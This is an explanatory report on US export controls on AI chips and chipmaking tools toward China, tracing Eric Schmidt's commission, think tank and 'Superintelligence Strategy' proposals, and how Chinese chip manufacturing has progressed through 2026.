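# Eric Schmidt on chip export controls and AI competition with China

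## What are chip export controls, and what part has Eric Schmidt played in them?

An export control is a rule that bars companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to keep China from buying the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and the machines that would let Chinese factories make comparable ones. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired a national commission that had already recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines in March 2021. He has continued to argue for limits on China's access, and in May 2026 he said that the controls were beginning to fail.

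### From design to finished chip

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers, adjusting the model slightly, and repeating the process. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Huawei Ascend processor, does a great many at once. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), this makes AI chips suited to training and running advanced models.

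Developers of leading AI models wire together thousands of chips, often tens of thousands, to get enough compute, the processing power needed to train or run the models. At *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a Council on Foreign Relations briefing in December 2025, the think tank's technology analyst Chris McGuire called computing power the biggest American advantage over China in AI. He judged the two countries level or China ahead on data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications. McGuire favours strict controls, and others would assess the two countries differently, but his argument explains why Washington chose to restrict chips.

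Nvidia's H200 chip has been at the centre of the dispute since late 2025. Nvidia designs it in California but owns no factory that could make it, so the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it on a process from its 5nm family. Labels like 16nm, 7nm and 5nm name successive generations of manufacturing processes, each finer than the last. The numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and usually more computation for the same electricity. The H200 also has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor. This memory comes from a handful of specialist firms and is itself in short supply.

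TSMC in turn depends on other companies' machines. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. EUV lithography, the most advanced method, uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous method, immersion DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres and puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Official documents sometimes call it ArF immersion, after the argon fluoride laser that produces the light. A factory can print finer patterns with immersion DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

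The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). It also leads in immersion DUV, where its only established rival is the Japanese firm Nikon. Besides lithography machines, chip factories need machines that lay down thin films of material, etch them away and inspect the result. They buy these mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

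A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that only one or a few countries can perform. Whoever controls it can deny the product to everyone downstream. The United States holds several, in chip design and in some of the tools, but the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea hold others. Allen and Goldston cite the consulting firm Accenture's estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. They conclude that American controls can succeed only if allied governments act too.

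### What a government can restrict

Chip export controls most directly target finished AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods that need a licence and describes each by its technical properties. AI chips above a certain performance level are on the list, regardless of maker or brand name.

Export controls on finished chips limit the compute that Chinese companies can buy now, while controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese factories will be able to produce some years later. A government can impose either without the other, and much of the confusion in public argument about "chip controls" comes from treating them as the same policy.

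Governments can also restrict particular uses. An item that normally needs no licence then needs one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for a listed purpose. The October 2022 rules applied this kind of control to the production of advanced chips in China. For logic chips, which do calculations, the bureau defined "advanced" as 16nm or finer. Allen and Goldston describe how the same rules also required American citizens and companies to get a licence to support such production, even where no American product was involved.

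Two further powers apply across these controls. The Entity List names companies, including Huawei, that sellers may not supply without a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so it can bind a factory in Taiwan. In December 2024 the bureau widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. Allen and Goldston read that as now meaning practically any chip, since almost every chip factory has some American machines. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which run their own controls.

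How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on how officials treat applications. They may weigh each one on its merits, known in the regulations as case-by-case review, or refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them, a policy called presumptive denial. The largest change in American chip policy in the past year was a move from presumptive denial to case-by-case review for one class of chip.

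### Schmidt's roles

Schmidt has been involved in export controls as an adviser, an author and a funder of other people's policy work, but he has never written or administered an export rule. He was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then executive chairman, first of Google and later of its parent company Alphabet, until January 2018.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 to advise the president and Congress. Schmidt chaired the fifteen-member commission, which issued its final report in March 2021. The report's discussion of semiconductors dealt mainly with chipmaking tools and American manufacturing. Later that year, as the commission was closing, Schmidt co-founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he chairs. It took over much of the commission's agenda and some of its staff.

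In March 2025, Schmidt published the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They propose, among other measures, what they call compute security, which means knowing where AI chips are and keeping them out of unauthorised hands.

Some of these writings are better evidence of Schmidt's own views than others. The best evidence is the articles he signed alone and his interviews, followed by "Superintelligence Strategy", which he wrote with only two co-authors. The commission's report is weaker evidence because it had to be acceptable to fifteen people, several of them from large technology companies. SCSP's publications are also weaker evidence because staff write most of them.

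### American rules on selling AI chips to China

The Biden administration issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022, and Allen and Goldston describe it as the reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The rule included the second threshold because AI models are trained on many linked chips. Nvidia's best products, the A100 and the new H100, exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data at a speed just under the limit. These were legal to sell, and the bureau later judged that they gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

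In October 2023 the bureau dropped the threshold for data exchange and relied instead on total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A second measure, performance for a given area of silicon, stopped designers from getting round the limit with many small chips. The H800 now needed a licence. The revision also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the new limits.

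In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much broader than its earlier controls. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. A companion rule, also from January 2025, survived. It requires contract manufacturers such as TSMC to presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless the designer is on an approved list or other evidence shows otherwise.

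The US government reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export the chip to China after all, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in the December briefing that Beijing had not asked for the H20's release.

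The H200 decision mattered more because the H200 is a far stronger chip, the best of Nvidia's previous generation, known as Hopper. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. The newer Blackwell chips were not included. The following month, according to ABC News's timeline, the bureau issued a rule allowing case-by-case review of applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to security and supply conditions. Such applications had previously faced a presumption of denial.

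On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October but was no longer shipping them. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

That same week the government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent, in data centres abroad, the chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold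 as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s. The bureau reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Data centres that already rent out compute on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule narrows the ways some foreign chip designers can overcome the presumption that contract manufacturers apply, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Throughout the rule, the bureau now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order requires the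 term.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Members of both parties asked about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List ten days earlier (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, Huang denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

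The hearing changed no rule. As of early December 2026, Chinese buyers still cannot buy Blackwell chips. They can legally buy the H200 under individual licences, but Nvidia is not shipping it. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published by the research firm Rhodium Group the day before the hearing, treats withdrawal of the H200 licences as one possible course but rates a muddle between tighter and looser policy as more likely. Congress may settle part of this, and McGuire expects it to pass three measures before the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban the export to China of all of ASML's immersion DUV chipmaking machines.

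## What did Schmidt's commission recommend in 2021, and was a two-generation lead kept?

Schmidt's commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips. It proposed denying China the best lithography machines and subsidising American chip factories, but it did not propose the restrictions on AI chip sales that followed in October 2022. By the commission's measure, the lead in manufacturing was still at least two generations in 2026. It is harder to say how much the controls contributed, because Chinese chipmakers were about two generations behind long before anyone restricted their access to machines.

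### The goal of a two-generation lead

The commission measured the manufacturing lead in process generations. By its figures for early 2021, TSMC and Samsung were producing 5nm chips, while the best Chinese firms had reached 12nm. That gap was two generations, because 12nm is a refinement of the 16nm and 14nm generation and the next full steps are 7nm and 5nm. The gap is three generations if the short-lived 10nm process is counted as a separate step.

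This lead belonged to TSMC, which is Taiwanese, and Samsung, which is South Korean, rather than to American factories. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, said at the report's launch that the United States was 110 miles from going from two generations ahead to perhaps two behind. He was referring to China absorbing Taiwan, as the remarks reproduced by the consulting firm WestExec show.

The commissioners also warned that the advantage could shrink as chips approached physical limits. Each further reduction in transistor size costs more and yields a smaller benefit, so followers can catch up if the leader slows down.

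### Tight controls on machines, light ones on chips

In its *Blueprint for Action*, which accompanied the final report, NSCAI recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt the same policy of presumptively denying exports of high-end chipmaking tools to China. It named EUV machines and components such as their light sources and mirrors, as well as immersion DUV machines, which it said could produce chips at 16nm and below.

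The Dutch government had been withholding EUV machines since 2019. The new part of the commission's recommendation was immersion DUV, as van Gerven pointed out at the time in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. The commission expected that these controls would make it difficult for China to build leading-edge factories and would hurt its existing, less advanced ones by complicating repairs. It suggested working with Japan and the United Kingdom to look at other chokepoints, such as atomic layer etching tools, if the controls proved too weak.

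The commission recommended controls on chipmaking machines because so few countries make them. It thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail, since algorithms are widely available. It also warned against sweeping controls on general-use chips, because it expected such controls to damage American chip companies and possibly make the United States less competitive overall.

The commission asked for much less on high-end AI chips. American sellers would have to certify that the chips would not be used for human rights abuses, particularly mass surveillance. They would also have to send the Bureau of Industry and Security a quarterly report on the quantities and buyers of chips sold to China. The commission conceded that these rules would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. It wanted to keep American firms from contributing to abuses and let the government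 see where the chips went. The October 2022 licence requirement went well beyond these recommendations.

The commission also drafted an executive order with a three-part test for new controls:

1. A control must be clearly defined and aimed at a chokepoint, where it would affect a competitor's national security capabilities more than American industry.
2. It must have a clear strategic objective and take account of how long, and at what cost, the competitor could develop its own alternative.
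3. The United States must coordinate it with allies that can make the same technology. Otherwise American firms lose the sales and the competitor buys elsewhere.

The draft order describes controls as a way to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks". By that standard, a Chinese 7nm chip does not by itself show that the policy failed. In its chapter summary, *Technology Protection*, NSCAI argued that slowing competitors could preserve American defence advantages for a long time.

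When the report came out, Schmidt put less stress on export controls than on other needs, and VentureBeat quoted him as saying that to win in AI "we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership".

### Subsidies and Schmidt's investments

The money was to come partly through a 40% refundable tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, which would pay a company the difference in cash if the credit exceeded its tax bill. The commission also asked for about $12 billion for research over five years. It saw the subsidies and the export controls as complementary, because new American factories would buy machines that toolmakers could no longer sell to China. It thought these sales would matter especially to allied governments worried about their own companies.

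Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. According to SIA, the American chip industry's trade association, the act's main provisions were a 25% tax credit, $39 billion in manufacturing grants and $13 billion for research and related programmes. The credit was smaller than the commission wanted, but Congress added large grants, and the research money was close to the commission's figure. A 2025 tax law raised the credit to 35%. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Oxman (2026) put China's planned chip investment at $142 billion, $67 billion more than his figure for total support under the CHIPS Act.

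Schmidt's part in the subsidies led to a conflict-of-interest complaint. In July 2023 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, an investigation based on meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other public documents. The group found that Schmidt had advised lawmakers on a forerunner of the act and campaigned for the legislation while he and his network held chip investments. The Schmidt Family Foundation owned shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, NXP and On Semiconductor, and an investment firm he founded held nearly a million shares in Navitas. In July 2022 Schmidt called the bill "vital" in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal* without mentioning his financial interest.

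A spokesperson replied that Schmidt had volunteered his time on government committees under both parties and had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements". America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund that the group linked to Schmidt, said it had not applied for or received CHIPS Act money.

The reply covers what Schmidt had to disclose to the government, but not whether he should have told the newspaper's readers about his investments. Still, the Tech Transparency Project did not show that he had received any of the subsidies or that his holdings had changed the commission's advice. The complaint is strongest on the subsidies, because his interests in export controls are mixed. Holding back Chinese factories helps TSMC, but limits on AI chip exports, which Schmidt later supported, reduce Nvidia's sales.

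According to the same investigation, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations worked under Schmidt at the commission before joining the White House science office. His support for controls is therefore not fully independent of the commission's.

### What happened to the controls on tools

The Netherlands kept its ban on EUV exports. On immersion DUV, the allies followed the commission's advice late and only in part.

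In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement to restrict some lithography tools, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Japan then extended its controls to more equipment related to immersion DUV. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion machines in late 2023 and widened its controls in September 2024. By then, about two years had passed since the first American rules, giving Chinese firms time to stockpile equipment.

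Chinese buyers used the time to buy immersion DUV machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, draws on sales data from the five largest toolmakers and reports that Chinese buyers took 26% of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. When the newest models became unavailable, they switched to an older one, the NXT:1980i, and nearly tripled their orders for it between 2023 and 2024. American rules required a licence to send it to certain advanced Chinese factories, but other factories could still buy it. The NXT:1980i can also produce 7nm chips with repeated exposures, so it fits the commission's description of what should be denied.

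These percentages count machines, so they overstate China's financial importance to ASML. In 2024 China accounted for 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold but 36% of its sales revenue, because the EUV machines sold elsewhere cost far more. The committee wants much stricter controls but does not allege that any of the sales were illegal.

The figures also support the commission's warning about acting without allies. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' combined sales to Chinese companies already on US restriction lists fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs over the same period, to about $4.2 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

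US licensing was also looser than presumptive denial. The US government had put SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, on the Entity List in December 2020, but presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. Officials approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thought the approved equipment was very likely for older processes.

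The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would go further than the commission did on immersion DUV by also restricting support for machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The commission had wanted allies to align by agreement, and the Dutch government objects to being forced. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

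### Chinese manufacturing in 2026

SMIC at first made faster progress than one might have expected from the commission's figures. By 2022 it was selling 7nm chips made without EUV machines. That narrowed the gap to about one generation, until Samsung and TSMC moved to 3nm that year.

Since then SMIC has improved its 7nm process without clearly getting beyond it. The best recent evidence comes from Huawei's Kirin 9030, a smartphone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, its third version of the process. The research firm SemiAnalysis took one apart in June 2026 and found that its closest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre, which is tighter than on 18A, Intel's newest process. But James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, also reported that SMIC's process was 38% behind Intel's in transistor density. Density depends on more than wire spacing. Intel, for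 example, saves space by running the power supply through the back of the chip.

A fairer comparison is with TSMC's N6, a 7nm-family process from 2020. SMIC has reached a comparable density but cannot match the performance or efficiency of modern processes, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, summarising the SemiAnalysis findings, reported high costs, low yields and performance equal to that of leading phones from three years earlier.

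By the commission's way of counting, 7nm is two generations behind 3nm, and three behind Intel's 18A if that counts as the next step. SMIC is also developing a 5nm process that uses immersion DUV. The American Enterprise Institute researchers cite estimates that this process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips may work. If SMIC can produce 5nm chips in volume, the gap will shrink by one generation.

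So the lead survived, but that alone is weak evidence that the controls worked. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (Ezell, 2024) quotes Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights as saying that Chinese firms had been two generations behind both five and ten years earlier. Two generations may be the usual distance between China and the leaders.

The better argument for the controls is that SMIC would probably have reached 5nm sooner and at lower cost with an EUV machine. It had a contract for one, which expired before delivery in 2019 under American pressure on the Dutch government. SMIC has instead spent years getting more out of immersion DUV, and the House committee found only limited growth in China's capacity for advanced logic chips. The controls probably stopped the gap from closing, though nobody can say how much it would have closed without them.

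### Huawei's AI chips

A new generation of AI chips does not require a new generation of manufacturing process. Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell while staying within TSMC's 5nm family, gaining performance from larger packages, faster memory and better design. A country that is two or three generations behind in manufacturing can therefore be less far behind in AI chips.

Huawei's most powerful AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was somewhat weaker than Nvidia's Hopper chips, so it was about one Nvidia generation behind. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Nvidia's Blackwell products have roughly two to four times the 910C's performance, depending on the version. Some of that difference exists because the larger Blackwell products combine several processors.

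The gap in the number of chips is much wider. The US government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the highest estimate the committee cites is 800,000. American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. Even the highest estimate for Huawei is less than 6% of that, and this comparison doesn't account for the Ascend's lower performance.

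According to the American Enterprise Institute researchers, most of the 800,000 Huawei chips used stockpiled silicon that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. They estimate that China's current production capacity is 1–2% of the American-led chip industry's. As those stockpiles run out, Huawei's sales will better reflect what Chinese factories can produce.

The two researchers expect China's immersion machines to be able to produce the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei is aiming for in 2026. That is enough for 800,000 chips like the 910C, which contains two dies. They estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 alone, and that each can make at most 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. If a 7nm wafer needs around 100 passes, those machines could process about two million wafers a year running nonstop. A wafer has room for roughly 60 large AI dies, so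 Huawei's target would take fewer than 150,000 wafers even if four out of five dies failed.

This is an upper limit, since the machines also make other chips and lithography is only one step in production. But it is so high that lithography is unlikely to limit Huawei in 2026. A more likely constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies are only beginning to make. The analysis behind the 800,000 estimate for 2025 projects that Huawei's output of the 910C will fall to around 300,000 in 2026 if memory remains the bottleneck.

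## What did Schmidt want chip controls to achieve between 2022 and 2025?

Schmidt wanted to preserve an American lead over China in chips, and by 2025 he also wanted to keep compute away from terrorists and rogue states. His think tank, SCSP, called for blocking China's access to advanced chips in September 2022, a month before the government restricted them. "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper he co-authored in March 2025, added a plan to track every high-end AI chip. The two aims are in some tension, because the paper also predicts that a great power will sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead in AI.

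### From tools to finished chips

The 2021 commission had asked for little more than certificates and quarterly reports on sales of high-end chips. SCSP went much further in *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). It argued in the economics chapter, *Restoring the Sources of Techno-Economic Advantage*, that China was using chips from American and allied firms for its AI and its military modernisation, and that the United States and its allies must block its access to them. Companies would have to show that their sales of cutting-edge chips to China did not help its military or contribute to human rights abuses.

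SCSP also thought that existing export controls were failing and that withholding EUV machines had not been enough to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. It wanted to block China's access to chipmaking tools but did not say at which process generation the ban should start, whereas the commission had targeted only high-end tools. It wanted limits on expertise and capital too, and pointed out that American investors had taken part in 58 deals with China's chip industry since 2017.

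These are SCSP's positions more than Schmidt's. He signed the report's preface with Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, but the preface doesn't discuss chip controls, and SCSP credits the report to its staff.

Schmidt kept the two-generation target in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus* in spring 2022, though the chapter's main text does not include it. He wrote that the United States must stay "at least two generations ahead of China in state-of-the-art microelectronics" and connected this goal to funding for American chip factories. He mentioned export controls separately, as one of several "targeted tools" for protecting critical industries. He thought cutting the ties with China that foster basic research and benefit American companies would be counterproductive, and he wanted to decouple only where a link created an unacceptable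 vulnerability, for example in technology with clear military uses. SCSP's position in September was therefore tougher than the one Schmidt had taken alone that spring.

The Biden administration abandoned the target at an SCSP summit the same year. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States used to think it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" but now had to keep "as large a lead as possible", according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. The October 2022 rule put this into practice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged in *Seismic Shift* that the rule was meant to slow Chinese development dramatically, "if not freeze" it. This was more ambitious than the commission's aim of slowing competitors without expecting to stop them.

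SCSP approved of the rule but did not consider it sufficient. In its *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023), it wrote that the controls had hurt China's chip industry. It put China two to three generations behind in making leading-edge logic chips, even after SMIC's first 7nm products. SCSP was describing where China stood, not setting a goal. The plan is mostly about research, and SCSP left export controls to an appendix, where it called protective measures warranted but "no substitute for an acceleration of innovation".

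One reason for that emphasis was the approaching end of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. SCSP therefore proposed competing in new kinds of computing, including by building a fault-tolerant quantum computer with one million qubits by 2028. It also wanted allied research on tamper-proof packaging and on ways of tracing chips through the supply chain. Schmidt proposed similar hardware features in 2025.

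### Treating AI chips like enriched uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that races to control it alone, by means ranging from covert hacking to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Alongside this deterrence, they propose competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and military, and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly through compute security.

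Its main goal, they write, is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both take intricate processes and large resources to make. More fissile material can make a more powerful bomb, and more compute can make a more capable AI model. Unlike algorithms or data, both chips and uranium are also physical objects that inspectors can count.

The comparison works only if compute largely determines what AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They add that scaling laws, the formulas relating compute to performance, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that enormous differences in compute matter, but weaker evidence about the smaller differences that export controls might create between two great powers.

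Suppose a model's capability rises by one step each time its developer uses ten times as much compute. A country with half its rival's compute would then be only about 0.3 steps behind, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, while a country with a tenth would be one step behind. Better algorithms could make up some of either gap.

A chip shortage hurts more when a country wants to run AI models on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of a skilled labour force, so that economic power will depend on both how many chips a country has and how capable its models are. With a tenth of the chips, a country can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model. Controls could therefore greatly harm China's economy while leaving its best models fairly close to the American ones.

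The uranium comparison works less well once a model has been trained. Schmidt contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in his 2022 essay, writing that trained AI systems are hard to track because people can copy them easily and run them on relatively small machines. A terrorist group with a stolen or open-weight model may need few chips. To address this, the 2025 paper separately proposes protecting trained models from theft and agreeing internationally not to publish the most dangerous ones.

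### A record of every chip

Under the paper's licensing scheme, sellers of high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. Hendrycks and colleagues think the government could introduce the scheme quickly because the Bureau of Industry and Security already runs a licensing system. The main change from the existing rules is that officials would keep tracking chips after their sale.

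Inspectors would then compare the records with what they found in data centres. The paper proposes more enforcement officers, in-person visits, cameras that reveal tampering and satellite searches for undeclared sites. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments. Owners would also have to prove that they had scrapped any chips they reported as broken or obsolete, so that the chips did not return to the market.

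The chips themselves would help with enforcement. Much of this could come through firmware, the code closest to a chip's hardware, which manufacturers can update without redesigning the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that protect corporate customers' data, and the authors would adapt these for several purposes:

- **Location.** A chip would exchange signals with several landmarks and work out its position from the delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A chip in an unauthorised area could switch itself off.
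- **Permission to run.** A chip would regularly need a fresh cryptographic signature from its provider, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. Without the signature it would stop working.
- **Limits on use.** A chip could refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large unauthorised cluster. It could also require permission to switch between running models and training them.

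Manufacturers could also add physical protection, such as seals and motion sensors. The paper presents these features as an imperfect supplement to export controls, intended to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

CSIS argues in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which is not a reply to the paper, that chips are harder to control than the tools used to make them. Governments have a fair chance of controlling the tools, which are heavy, sell in small numbers and need expert installation and maintenance. Factories make chips by the millions, and smugglers can hide them easily. This supports the commission's original preference for controlling tools. Location checks would partly answer the objection, since a hidden chip is of little use if it won't run.

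But location checks work only if the chip's designer cooperates. CSIS reports that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million chiplets for its Ascend 910 processors. Huawei designed those processors and would have no reason to add American location checks to them. The checks also miss older chips that lack the necessary features. And a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent compute in Malaysia without any chip leaving its recorded location. The American rule on remote access addresses that problem by focusing on the customer.

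The power to switch chips off might also deter buyers. A foreign government may hesitate to build its AI industry on processors that need regular permission from an American company. The stricter this requirement, the more attractive Chinese chips without it become, provided China can make enough to export.

### Chip factories at home

"Superintelligence Strategy", which Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, recommends that countries build factories for advanced AI chips at home and subsidize the higher cost. The paper describes Taiwan as the sole source of high-end AI chips and says many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade in double digits. An invasion could cut off the West's supply of new AI chips and turn its "decisive" advantage into a Chinese one. China would suffer less because it has been spending the equivalent of a CHIPS Act every year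 on its own industry.

Domestic chip production is the most consistent part of Schmidt's position. The commission, his 2022 essay and the 2025 paper all call for American factories and mention the danger of depending on Taiwan. The paper adds the economic argument that if AI agents can do valuable work, a country with more chips can run more agents.

Factories would protect the American chip supply even if China caught up and, unlike export controls, they take nothing away from China. A government could therefore accept either this proposal or the paper's controls without the other.

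### Rogue actors or China?

"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers and on compute security to limit what rogue actors can do. It also expresses hope that China will help. It suggests that China might track its own AI chips out of self-preservation, the same reason the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

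But the paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that acquires chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. The paper also rejects a "hands-off" strategy of selling chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, as neither credible nor coherent. A diagram in its expert version lists export controls next to domestic manufacturing as a means of competitiveness. The section on chip factories ends with a transition to a "restrictive" chip strategy, but the next section is about immigration for AI scientists. The paper thus treats export controls as a way to compete with China, but doesn't argue for that use in its discussion of competitiveness.

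Some of these positions are easy to reconcile. A country that tracks chips has to stop all smuggling, because it cannot know where a diverted shipment will end up. It can also reject unrestricted sales while still allowing some. The paper says that chips should go to "legitimate actors for legitimate purposes", but it doesn't settle whether an ordinary Chinese cloud company qualifies. Whether the licensed H200 sales that Washington later allowed meet this standard depends on the answer.

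Still, chip controls are better suited to restraining China than to stopping terrorists. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres, which inspectors and satellites can find, but running a copied model may take very few. The paper also mentions rogue regimes, and controls make more sense against those that want large clusters, but China has by far the greatest unmet demand for restricted chips.

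### Can a lasting lead coexist with deterrence?

In explaining deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* says that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". It also argues that compute largely determines capability. If both claims are true, sufficiently effective chip controls will eventually put China at a disadvantage it won't accept, giving it a reason to attack American AI projects. Less effective controls would be safer but would achieve less.

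The paper's warning about Taiwan strengthens this objection. It says a decisive Chinese advantage in AI capabilities could make China a "unipolar force". Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the decisive chip advantage that the paper says the West already has.

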